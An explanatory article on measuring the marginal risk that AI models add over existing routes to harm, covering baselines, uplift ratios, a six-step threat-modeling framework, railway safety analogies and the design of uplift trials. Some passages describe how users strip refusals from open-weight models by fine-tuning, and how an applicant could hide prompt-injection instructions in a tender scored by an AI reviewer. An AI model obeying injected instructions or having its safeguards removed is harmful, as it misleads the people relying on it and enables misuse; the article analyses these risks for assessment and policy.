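# Comparing AI-enabled and non-AI routes to harm, and keeping the comparison current as open models improve

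## Comparing an AI route to harm with the routes that already exist

The marginal risk of an AI model is the risk of some harm when the model is available minus the risk of that harm when it is not. AI developers, governments and researchers use this comparison to decide whether a model is safe to release and which protections it needs. The idea is older than AI. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025). Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the debate over downloadable AI models needed the same kind of comparison. Within a year, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the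 science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recorded a high-level consensus that the risks of releasing models openly should be judged this way.

A language model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen adds little except saved time if the same facts are on public web pages, so testing the model alone can make it look more dangerous than it is. Information may not even be the main obstacle if the person lacks laboratory skill or materials. In October 2023, researchers at MIT published a study of what a malicious user could learn from an open model and concluded that developers should avoid letting such models spread, but they had not checked what the same user could find online. In a summary of their own paper, Kapoor and colleagues call the study a cautionary tale, because follow-up studies by OpenAI and the research institute RAND made that check and found no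 significant advantage for people with language models. Those results concern the models of that time and are no reassurance about later ones.

A model can also greatly increase a person's ability to cause harm without revealing any secrets, for example by picking out the few relevant pages from thousands, finding the mistake in a failed attempt, or doing work the person would otherwise have to hire someone to do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body of leading AI developers, reserves the term "heightened marginal risk" for models that are more than an equally effective substitute for tools like search engines. Its example is a model that lets low-skilled people build chemical weapons that only well-resourced states could build before.

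### The basic terms

Suppose a person with no training in computing wants to steal a small firm's customer records. The theft is the *outcome*. The *actor* is the person, together with whatever skill, money, time and helpers they have. A *route* is the series of steps the actor takes to reach the outcome. Without AI, those steps might be reading guides, downloading ready-made hacking software and paying a specialist for the difficult part. An AI route replaces or speeds up some of those steps and usually leaves others unchanged. The *baseline* is the situation the AI route is compared with, including the tools, skills, time and money people have in it.

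*Absolute risk* is the total risk of the outcome, whatever its causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, which for deliberate misuse one can write roughly as

risk = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

*Marginal risk* is this quantity with the model minus its value at the baseline. It can be negative if the model helps defenders more than attackers.

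*Uplift* is narrower. It is the change in what people can achieve at a task when they have AI as well as the existing tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the extra ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable. An uplift experiment mostly measures the middle term of the product above, and the other two terms can change independently. A model that leaves the chance of success unchanged but makes each attempt take almost no time or money could still raise the risk, because more people would try more often. A large uplift may also add little risk if a bank or a laboratory supplier blocks the attempt at a later step.

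### Why the comparison is easier than the total

Nobody has good figures for the absolute risk of an AI-assisted catastrophe, because such events are rare, depend heavily on circumstances, and have little past evidence behind them. For these reasons, Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk generally easier to measure. Nuclear engineers can start from the historical failure rates of components, but AI developers, according to the Frontier Model Forum, rely mostly on qualitative judgments, and any numbers they have often come from consulting experts.

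Comparing two routes to harm requires less information than estimating the absolute risk of either. Researchers can give the same task to two similar groups, one with AI and one without, and compare the results without knowing how many people will attempt the real thing. If the number of attempts and the harm per success are the same for both routes, they cancel out of the ratio of the two risks. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the more ordinary problem of replacing an existing process with an AI system. When the correct answers are unknown or too expensive to collect, comparing the AI system with the existing process is more practical than scoring each against the correct answers.

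Comparing people's success with and without AI avoids only some of the work of estimating risk. If AI doubles people's success at a task, the real-world risk could go from one in a million to two in a million, or from one in ten to two in ten. Anyone who wants the marginal risk in lives or money also has to estimate the terms the comparison leaves out. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does this by first estimating the risk without language models, from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert advice, and then estimating what the models add. It also notes that loss of control, where an AI system operates outside anyone's control, has no baseline in the ordinary sense because the event cannot happen without AI.

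### Differences and ratios

Two common ways to express uplift are to subtract the baseline success rate from the success rate with AI, or to divide the success rate with AI by the baseline rate. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people with AI and H is the performance of people without it. A value of 1 means no uplift, and a value of 5 means that people perform five times as well with AI. Because the ratio has no units, researchers can use it to compare uplift across tasks that they score differently.

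The two measures can give very different impressions of the same result, as some invented figures show:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 50 | 2 |
| 50% | 55% | 50 | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4 | 5 |
| 0% | 5% | 50 | undefined |

In the first two rows AI produces the same number of additional successes. If every success does the same damage, the additional damage is also the same, yet measured as a ratio, one increase is a doubling and the other a minor improvement. The third row has the highest ratio and by far the fewest additional successes. The baseline also limits how high a ratio can go. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example, planning studies to detect a U of 5 or more, but no model could reach that value on a task where people already succeed more than 20% of the time, because a success rate can't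 exceed 100%. A study should therefore report both success rates, so that readers can calculate either measure.

When nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio requires division by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this case as infinite uplift and call it a "novel-capability flag". In their view, it calls for the highest level of scrutiny because the model has enabled someone to do a task they could not do at all before. The difference can still be calculated (50 more successes per 1,000 in the last row), but it doesn't show that nobody could succeed without the model.

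When no one in a small trial succeeds without AI, the true success rate may still be well above zero. With 20 participants, it could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The result also applies only to actors like those tested, since a task that is impossible for every novice may be routine for a specialist.

OpenAI draws a related line in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which describes its rules for dangerous capabilities. "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while "Critical" capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. "Critical" is the stricter category because the pathways must be new to the world, not just to one person. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it was then preparing.

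### Which baseline

All of this depends on the choice of baseline. Assessors have at least five to choose from:

- **People with the internet.** Participants attempt the task with search engines and other ordinary resources but no AI, the usual comparison in studies of weapons and cyber risks according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- **Human experts.** Evaluators set the model's own performance beside that of skilled people on the same task.
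- **The world at an earlier date.** OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical threats, which *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes, asks how much a model helps novices relative to the tools available in 2021.
- **The developer's previous model.** Testers compare a new version with the one it replaces.
- **A competitor's model.** A developer asks whether its model adds anything to what a rival's model already offers.

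These baselines test different things. A comparison with experts helps show whether a model could replace hired help, but is much less useful for judging whether a novice could follow its advice. Comparisons with humans often don't specify clearly who the humans were or how they worked. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) call for these comparisons to be more rigorous and transparent.

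The release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 shows how much the answer can depend on what a model is compared with. Before releasing the model, which anyone can download, OpenAI tested it on practical know-how and troubleshooting in biology. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model and about level with downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. So on this test, the release added almost nothing to what people could already download. It may have added a lot compared with a novice using a search engine in 2021, but the test didn't measure what a novice could do with the model's answers.

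*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts baselines into two groups. A *pre-AI baseline* leaves out modern AI systems. It might be the technology of early 2023, or internet search with AI blocked. A *post-AI baseline* includes the AI models already available. Suppose that 5% of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone, 9% with last year's downloadable model and 10% with a new one. The new model's uplift is five percentage points against the pre-AI baseline and one point against the post-AI baseline. Both figures are correct, but readers can learn very little from either one alone unless the report names its baseline. Developers have been inconsistent about this, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still described the problem in April 2026. Researchers also dispute whether a post-AI baseline is acceptable at all, since many small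 steps can add up to a large rise in absolute risk.

### Releases that nobody can undo

The consequences of an error in the comparison depend on how the developer releases the model. A model's weights are the numerical parameters set during training. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, run it on their own machines and modify it. People often call such models "open source", but most developers keep the training data and code private. A *closed model* is available only through its developer's service, such as a chatbot or an interface for programmers.

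The developer of a closed model can filter requests, watch for abuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. None of these safeguards apply to someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, and that person can also remove the model's trained refusals, sometimes with only a few training examples. Websites that host models can delete them, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier for casual malicious users. However, a determined person can still find a copy elsewhere, and the developer cannot make users install a corrected version. Because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call release one-directional in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

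If assessors underestimate a closed model's marginal risk, the additional harm continues until the developer notices and adds a safeguard. With an open-weight model, the harm can continue for as long as the copies remain useful.

An assessment that was right at release can also go out of date, because people fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) or connect it to better tools. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the altered version, which users without those skills can then download. They therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it, and acting at a lower level of measured capability than for a closed model.

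An open release does not always add much risk. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds little if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones. Closed models also have imperfect safeguards, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is inherently safe. But published weights cannot be recalled, which is a strong reason to finish the comparison before publishing them. The Chinese developer Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, and Z.AI then offered wider access through its own service. The company published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations, so until then it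 could still have decided to withhold them.

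## Reasoning from existing records with a six-step framework

An assessor can often make a first comparison without running an experiment. Court cases, security research and the manuals of existing tools show how people cause a particular kind of harm without AI, and what usually stops them. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for reasoning from such records. They adapted the steps from threat modeling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system, by what means and with what resources. They designed the steps for open-weight models, but an assessor can also use them for a closed model.

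### The six steps

1. *Threat identification.* The assessor picks one kind of misuse, describes how someone would carry it out, and says who that person is and what resources they have. "Cyberattacks" is too broad. Writing malicious software and finding flaws in other people's software need separate analyses, and researchers who lump them together can argue for a long time without noticing that they mean different things.

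2. *Existing risk.* How common and how serious is the harm without the model? An assessor who leaves this out will count old danger as new. The MIT study of pandemic pathogens had this gap, since it did not analyze how a lone attacker would attempt bioterrorism without a language model.

3. *Existing defenses.* These include technical measures, such as spam filters, and laws. Without this step, it is easy to mistake a means of harm for the harm itself. A model may write a convincing phishing email (a message that tricks the recipient into giving up a password or opening a harmful file), but the email does no damage if a filter catches it.

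4. *Evidence of marginal risk.* The assessor now compares the model with the situation described in the two previous steps. The model may only duplicate what people can already do, or present defenses may cope with it. It may also make something new possible, or produce so much harmful material that the police cannot keep up. Without this comparison, the assessor has shown a capability and nothing more. One study of disinformation, for example, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. Kapoor and colleagues replied that running fake accounts and evading moderators probably costs far more than the writing, so the saving may hardly matter.

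5. *Ease of defense.* Defenders will respond to a new threat, sometimes with the help of the same models. Assessors who ignore this will overestimate how long the added risk lasts, and those who take a fix for granted will underestimate it.

6. *Uncertainty and assumptions.* The assessor states what the verdict depends on, such as how fast models improve, how cheap they become to run and how quickly attackers adapt. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether the verdict has expired.

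### Seven earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to review seven studies, one for each kind of misuse commonly associated with open models: phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, bioweapons, voice-cloning scams, sexualized fake images and child sexual abuse material. They marked each step as clearly addressed, partly addressed or absent. Six of the seven studies were incomplete. On the fourth step, four studies offered no evidence of marginal risk and two offered only some.

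Thiel and colleagues (2023) produced the only complete study, on computer-generated images of child sexual abuse, and met the standard without a controlled experiment. They first measured the existing problem and found that photorealistic generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined. They described the laws and platform rules already in place, and traced most of the generated material to Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. They also explained how users had disabled its watermarks and described the weaknesses of other possible defenses.

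Kapoor and colleagues note that the six incomplete studies may still be sound, but that they do not show an increase in risk on their own. Some never set out to show one. A gap in the evidence also does not show that the marginal risk is low. The sample is small, with one study per subject, so "six out of seven" may not hold for the field as a whole.

### Finding flaws in software

The same paper then gives preliminary analyses of two cases. The first case is the use of AI to find vulnerabilities, the flaws through which an attacker can break into a system. The possible attackers range from lone hackers to groups working for a state.

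The risk was already considerable before language models. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Attackers also had automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Defenders can run the same tools on their own software first. Many also pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their protections so that one unnoticed flaw does not expose everything.

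On marginal risk, the paper reported that there was no known case of a malicious user successfully automating the search for flaws with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for the purpose, but it was unclear whether those tools used open models. Keeping a model closed might not have helped much, because programmers often ask chatbots to check code for flaws and a developer monitoring requests would struggle to pick out the attackers. In the paper's own test, ChatGPT and the open-weight model Llama 2 both found a recently disclosed flaw in the same piece of code.

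The prospects for defense looked good. Researchers had used language models to extend the coverage of a popular fuzzing tool, and Google had added them to its malware detection service. Defenders also know their own systems better than outsiders do. The authors therefore judged the marginal risk to be low. They assumed that defenders would keep their lead in access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not shift the balance sharply towards attackers.

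Much of this verdict rests on the absence of known attacks, which is weak evidence because successful attackers rarely explain their methods. A test on one short piece of code is not strong evidence either. The assumption about better models was probably the weakest part. Models have since become far better at finding flaws, so the verdict applies only to the models of early 2024.

### Sexualized fake images of real people

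In the second case, someone uses digital tools to turn pictures of a real person into sexual images without that person's consent. The people who do this are mostly individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram. They target both people they know and public figures.

Such images are older than generative AI. People made them with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot that used simpler machine learning had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women by 2020. Some people used the images for extortion. Existing defenses did little to stop people from making the images, because the software ran on ordinary computers and had already spread widely. Platforms could do more about distribution. For example, a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known images across several platforms.

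Open models greatly reduced the skill involved. Making a convincing fake in Photoshop takes practice. With an open image model, one person can fine-tune a version that produces sexual images of a particular victim, and others can then use that version without any expertise. The developer of a closed model can block such requests, but users of open models can easily get around the restrictions, as they did soon after Stable Diffusion was released in August 2022. There was also a record of real incidents with real victims, which the software case lacked.

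Defending against the new risk looked hard. Many image models run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody could realistically stop them from spreading. Authorities and platforms could still target the images and the models people had customized to make them. Legislators had also proposed penalties, but anonymous and encrypted channels limited what any law could achieve. In the framework's step on uncertainty, the main point was that people would go on misusing models already released even if future ones had perfect safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable as of early 2024.

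This verdict has firmer support than the one on software flaws because it rests on documented harm. The size of the marginal risk still depends on the baseline. Open models removed most of the work that Photoshop required, but the difference was smaller compared with the Telegram bot, which also required little skill. The authors did not estimate that smaller difference.

The problem has grown a great deal since then. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The count partly depends on how hard people search, but more searching is unlikely to explain a more than 250-fold increase. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced about 3 million sexualized images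 in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. That estimate is based on a sample and includes pictures of people in swimwear or underwear. It also does not separate altered photographs of real people from images of invented people.

Grok is a closed service, which complicates the comparison from 2024. In that comparison, the safeguards of closed image models counted as an advantage over open ones, but xAI's safeguards were too weak to provide it. An open image model adds less risk when compared with a poorly guarded closed service than with a well-guarded one, even though the total harm is greater. Still, xAI restricted the feature after a public outcry, and nobody can do that to the copies of open models on people's own computers.

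### Who has to prove what

Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework cannot determine whether a developer should release a model, because it has no method for weighing the added risk against the benefits of openness or the losses to society from keeping the model closed. It covers only dangers that people have already identified. It can show that several parties need to act together, but it cannot make them do so. To reduce fake sexual images, for instance, model developers would have to cooperate with social media companies and with sites like CivitAI, where people share customized image models.

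Another objection is that the framework puts the burden of proof on people who warn of a danger. Its advice to policymakers is that further interventions can be considered once research has reduced the uncertainty, if the marginal risk is large enough. Meanwhile, developers can keep releasing models. Outside researchers may get no access to a model before its release, and evidence from real incidents arrives only when it is too late to recall the weights.

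The paper responds that asking for evidence is different from declaring a model safe, since a marginal risk can still be large. It calls on governments to fund research into the risks and to keep that research independent of the developers. It also notes that restrictions have drawbacks. Developers of open models might find it impossible to obey a law that made them responsible for all later use. If a closed model gives attackers the same help, society would suffer these drawbacks for little gain in safety.

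Reasoning from existing records works well for harms that happen often. Within about two years of Stable Diffusion's release, there were enough recorded incidents to reach a verdict on fake images. The approach is much less convincing for rare catastrophes, because the records would exist only after a catastrophe had happened. Assessors therefore need other evidence before a model is released, such as trials that compare people using AI with an internet-only group. The six steps don't specify who must complete them, so a regulator could assign them to the developer.

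### Comparing two risks when neither is known

The European Union's (2013) railway regulation already requires whoever proposes a change to demonstrate that the risks are acceptable, and an independent body assesses the work. The proposer can follow recognized codes of practice, compare the new system with a similar existing one, or estimate the risk explicitly. If the proposer chooses the comparison and the two systems differ, the new one must be at least as safe. If the proposer can't show this, the new system needs additional safety measures.

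*Railway applications* (2001), a technical report on safety requirements, explains how engineers can use the performance of existing systems to set a limit on how often a hazard may occur in a new one. As with AI routes to harm, the comparison does not require the total risk of either system. If the doors on existing trains open by mistake once in ten million stops, the new doors must do so no more often. Engineers don't need to know how many of these mistakes injure a passenger, as long as the proportion is the same for both kinds of door.

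That proportion will be the same only if the circumstances are alike, so when a railway justifies a new system by comparing it with an existing one, the European Union requires the two to have similar functions and to run under similar operating and environmental conditions. The existing system must also have proved acceptably safe in use and still qualify for approval today.

The French version of the rule blocks another way of choosing an easy baseline. The official guide is *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), from STRMTG, the state's technical agency for ski lifts, trams and similar transport. It forbids a city from justifying a new tram that is less safe than other trams by arguing that it will take people out of cars, which are more dangerous still. According to the guide, allowing this argument would inevitably lower the safety of future tram and metro systems.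 A builder also can't offset a higher risk of derailments or collisions with fewer accidents to individual pedestrians. A new design with no comparable system needs an explicit risk analysis.

The railway rule only partly applies to AI misuse, because a new signaling system replaces the old one, while a new AI model leaves all the old routes to harm available. Attackers can choose whichever route suits them, or combine several. A model that is no more useful on average than existing tools can therefore still add risk, because it may help people who could not use them.

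### An AI reviewer for tenders

Railway-style comparison fits better when an AI system replaces an existing process, the situation for which Chen and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, designed MARIA in 2025. Such processes lack some of the correct answers needed to check their decisions. Some of these answers can never be known. For example, a court cannot find out what a person it kept in jail would have done on bail. Others arrive late, as when a supplier's quality may become clear only years after the contract. Some organizations would also rather not collect the answers.

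Under MARIA, the evaluator runs both systems on the same inputs and compares them in ways that require no answer key. One is predictability, meaning whether a system gives the same result when the evaluator repeats or rewords the question. The evaluator can also compare capability, for example through benchmark scores and speed, or have the systems compete in games such as trying to change each other's mind. One system counts as better only if it is at least as good on every chosen dimension and better on at least one. If the results conflict, the evaluator reports that the two systems cannot be ranked.

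The MARIA paper tests the first part of this procedure on an organization that scores written applications. Two people score each application, and a third steps in if their totals differ by too much. The organization wanted to replace one of the two with a language model. The human and AI reviewers both gave stable scores when scoring was repeated, but they scored at systematically different levels, and the AI was slightly more sensitive to rewording. The AI generally agreed with the human reviewers less than two humans agreed with each other. The test also found early signs of a mild shift in favor of large vendors. The AI saved time but made prompt injection possible, in which an applicant hides instructions to the model in the application. Under MARIA's rule, a mixed result like this would leave the two processes unranked.

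*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a similar case, a government system for evaluating tenders. On 200 synthetic tenders, inconsistency averaged 3.0% for pairs of human reviewers and 2.8% for human-AI pairs. The paper concludes that the government could safely adopt the AI reviewer.

The figures are too weak to support that conclusion. On 200 tenders, 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender. The 5% acceptance limit also applied to the inconsistency of the new pairs, not to the difference between new and old. An AI reviewer with 4.9% inconsistency would have passed, even though it would have been clearly worse than the human it replaced. Consistency is also a poor measure of correctness, because two reviewers with the same prejudice will agree.

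### When the old process was bad

Both tender studies assume that the human process was acceptable. Chen and colleagues say organizations usually believe this because the process has not caused a major failure or because nobody has a better one. Neither reason shows that the process works well. If human reviewers routinely underrate small firms, an AI that treats those firms fairly will disagree with the reviewers and look unreliable. An AI that also underrates small firms will pass the test, but "no worse than before" would then mean only that the unfairness had not increased.

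Lee and colleagues also reviewed 112 studies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. They found that claims of being no worse than a baseline often left out whether anyone had shown that the baseline was safe. The railway rule deals with this by requiring that the old system would still be approved today.

Some fields require more than parity. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes a criterion that has gained attention for automated driving, a "positive risk balance", which requires vehicles to perform statistically better than human drivers. British regulators use a principle called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) defines it as a duty to keep reducing a risk until any further reduction would be out of proportion to the benefit. By that standard, a government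 whose AI reviewer was exactly as unfair as the old panel would still have to correct the unfairness if it could do so at a reasonable cost.

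## Designing a fair non-AI comparison group

When existing records are too thin, researchers can run a randomized controlled trial. They randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. But the trial only measures uplift against the comparison group that the researchers created. The model will look more dangerous than it is if that group is weaker than a real attacker without AI would be, and safer than it is if the group is stronger.

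In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such trials, or were running one in mid-2025, about what had gone wrong. Seven of the 16 trials they discussed dealt at least partly with misuse. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how developers run their own trials.

### Who takes part

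Researchers can't recruit terrorists or criminal hackers, so they use students, professionals or other volunteers, whose motives and constraints are different. Cost also limits whom they can recruit. One interviewee wanted to study how lawyers use AI but used law students because lawyers' time was too expensive.

Participants who are too skilled usually make uplift look small, since many of them would succeed without the model. A trial with biology graduates could miss a large benefit to people who have never worked in a laboratory. A trial with experts can also overstate how much the model helps novices, because experts may notice mistakes that novices would act on. Researchers concerned about both novice and expert attackers need to test both groups.

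*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines drawn from fields with long experience of trials, such as medicine and economics. It recommends first measuring participants' expertise and their experience with AI, then randomizing within each level, so that one group does not get most of the experts by chance.

Some threats involve small teams, which can pool their skills and usually perform better without AI than individuals do. To study these threats, researchers have to assign whole teams to the AI or non-AI group, and each team counts as one result. Sixty people in teams of three provide only 20 results, which makes team trials expensive.

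Dropout can also bias the comparison. Participants without AI who find the task hardest are the most likely to quit, so if researchers analyze only the people who finish, the comparison group is too strong and uplift looks too small. The guidelines give this case as an example of an inflated effect, but the effect would be inflated only if researchers counted everyone who quit as a failure.

### Tools, time and money

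Vaccaro and colleagues want participants without AI to keep search engines, documentation and whatever else people normally have. Uplift looks too large if these participants lose a tool that a real attacker would use, and too small if they get help that the attacker could not, such as a friendly expert. Among the trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed, some allowed only basic internet search, while others provided human experts or alternative software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant. If a trial removed both from the comparison group, its estimate of Copilot's benefits would include those of autocomplete.

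The AI group should keep all the ordinary tools too. It should not get other advantages along with the model, such as a better interface or a step-by-step work plan, because their benefits would then count as uplift.

When a model mainly saves people time, the time limit can determine whether a trial shows a difference in success rates. Suppose novices need 30 hours for a task with the internet alone and 10 hours with AI. Only the AI group would succeed in a 15-hour trial, but both groups would succeed in a 40-hour trial. Each result applies to attackers with about that much time. Researchers can avoid some of this problem by recording how long people took as well as whether they succeeded. Readers often can't tell which attackers a trial represents because developers may not report whether participants had a day or a week, as one interviewee complained. Budgets for materials and paid services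 raise the same issue.

The number of attempts also matters, because real attackers can usually try again and a trial that allows only one attempt may exaggerate the uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein over three days. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI succeeded and one without. After a second attempt, the paper reports totals of four and three, although its description of the individual attempts adds up to only two successes without AI. On either count, the AI group went from three times as many successes as the other group to at most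 twice as many.

### Motivation

A volunteer may lose interest after an afternoon on a problem that a determined attacker might work on for months. Low effort probably hurts the internet-only group more than the AI group, because searching and reading take more persistence than asking a chatbot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, warns that a lack of time, tools or incentives can make the baseline artificially low, which overstates the model's risk. Bonuses for success help, but Paskov and colleagues note that they also give the internet-only group a reason to cheat by using AI.

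Participants know whether they have AI, so researchers can't control for expectations with a placebo, as drug trials do. People without AI may become discouraged, which inflates the measured uplift, or work harder to prove that they don't need AI, which lowers it. People with AI may try harder because they expect to do well. Researchers can at least prevent graders from knowing who had AI, and can check records of active working time for differences in effort.

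### Training and safeguards in the AI group

A trial can also underestimate uplift if participants in the AI group use the model poorly. One of the practitioners expected little uplift in a person who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. People often don't know what a model can do. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for example, participants may not realize that they can upload pictures of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Others rely on the model so heavily that they forget to search the internet.

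Most of the researchers interviewed for that standard thought participants should have training or experience with AI when a trial is meant to measure the most a model can do. But if only the AI group is trained, its members may learn some biology along with the prompting advice, which would make the trial overstate uplift. Training both groups largely prevents this bias.

How much to train participants in using AI depends on the trial's purpose. Safety decisions often depend less on how well people use AI today than on how well they will use it a few years after launch. A trial with untrained users is therefore likely to understate the risk of an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw after release.

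Researchers also have to choose whether to test the model with its safeguards on. A trial with safeguards on measures what the protected service adds for people who can't get around them, so it understates the uplift from an open-weight release. A trial with safeguards off measures what the model adds for people who can get around them, or for anyone once the weights are public, so it overstates the uplift from a well-protected service. Ideally, researchers would run both versions. The extra training that removes refusals can damage a model's abilities, so the version without safeguards is not always more capable. *STREAM (ChemBio)* mentions two tests on which an OpenAI model scored better with its safeguards on.

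### Keeping AI out of the internet-only group

Search engines now show AI-written answers above ordinary results, and many everyday programs have built-in AI assistants, so participants in the internet-only group can receive AI help without asking for it. If researchers leave these features on, uplift looks smaller. Blocking them gives a cleaner pre-AI baseline, provided the blocking does not also disable useful pages and tools.

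Participants in the internet-only group may also use AI deliberately. In a drug trial, people in the comparison group would probably struggle to get the drug, as one interviewee observed, but people with internet access can easily open a chatbot. Suppose a task has a success rate of 5% without AI and 25% with it, and that a fifth of the internet-only group secretly uses AI. That group's success rate rises to 9%, so the measured difference falls from 20 percentage points to 16, and the ratio from 5 to about 2.8.

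Researchers have tried several remedies:

- They provide restricted laptops or block AI sites on the network.
- They monitor what participants do and remove those who break the rules.
- They offer an amnesty after the study, in which people can admit to using AI without losing their pay or facing another penalty.
- They schedule the two groups at different times, so that people with AI don't pass on what they have learned.

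Removing the people who cheated can bias the result in the opposite direction. If the most determined participants are the ones who cheat, those who remain are less determined, and the baseline is too low. The guidelines therefore recommend comparing everyone as assigned, then making a second estimate that corrects for who actually used AI. In the example, the researchers would divide the 16-point difference by 0.8, the difference between the groups in the share of people using AI, to recover the true 20 points. The correction works only if they know how many people cheated and if AI helped the cheaters about as much as it helped everyone else.

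The model may change during a trial. A cybersecurity practitioner noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had begun to refuse more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches every participant at once, the comparison is still fair, but its results apply to a changing system instead of one model. If participants use different versions at the same time, the researchers no longer know what they are comparing. Trials that last for months are most at risk. Developers could prevent the problem by keeping a fixed version available until the trial ends. Researchers studying an open-weight model can keep their own copy.

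### People who will not work without AI

Even a perfectly enforced ban on AI fails to create a fair comparison group if the people who benefit most from AI refuse to accept it. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, described this problem in an update on its trials with software developers (METR, 2026). The developers proposed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals included no effect.

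METR considers the second set of figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI. The study therefore lost developers and tasks that AI was likely to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

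Misuse trials usually give everyone a fixed task, so participants can't hold back tasks they would rather do with AI, but they can still refuse to join. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to work without AI. It is also considering assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout, but then more developers would refuse and real effects would be harder to detect.

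The trial may also be biased in the opposite direction, because people who have lost the habit of working without AI may do worse than similar people did a few years ago. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The trial would then overstate uplift against a true pre-AI baseline. METR did not measure this effect, so it is unclear how far it offsets the first bias.

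### Testing the AI on its own

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The uplift is the difference in results between people with AI and people alone. The AI-alone condition shows whether that uplift comes from people combining their own judgment with the model's advice or simply passing on the model's own answer.

To separate the two, the authors define a synergy ratio, S = HAI / max(H, AI). HAI and H are the scores with and without AI from their uplift ratio, and AI is the model's score on its own. S is above 1 only if the combination beats the better of the two working separately. Here are two invented cases:

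| People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Uplift ratio | Synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 30% | 6 | 6 |
| 5% | 60% | 30% | 6 | 0.5 |

A trial without the middle condition would show the same uplift in both cases. In the first, the model is nearly useless without a person, so the user's skill still limits the danger. In the second, people make the model less effective, so an attacker who let it work on its own would succeed twice as often as the participants did, and the trial would seriously understate the risk.

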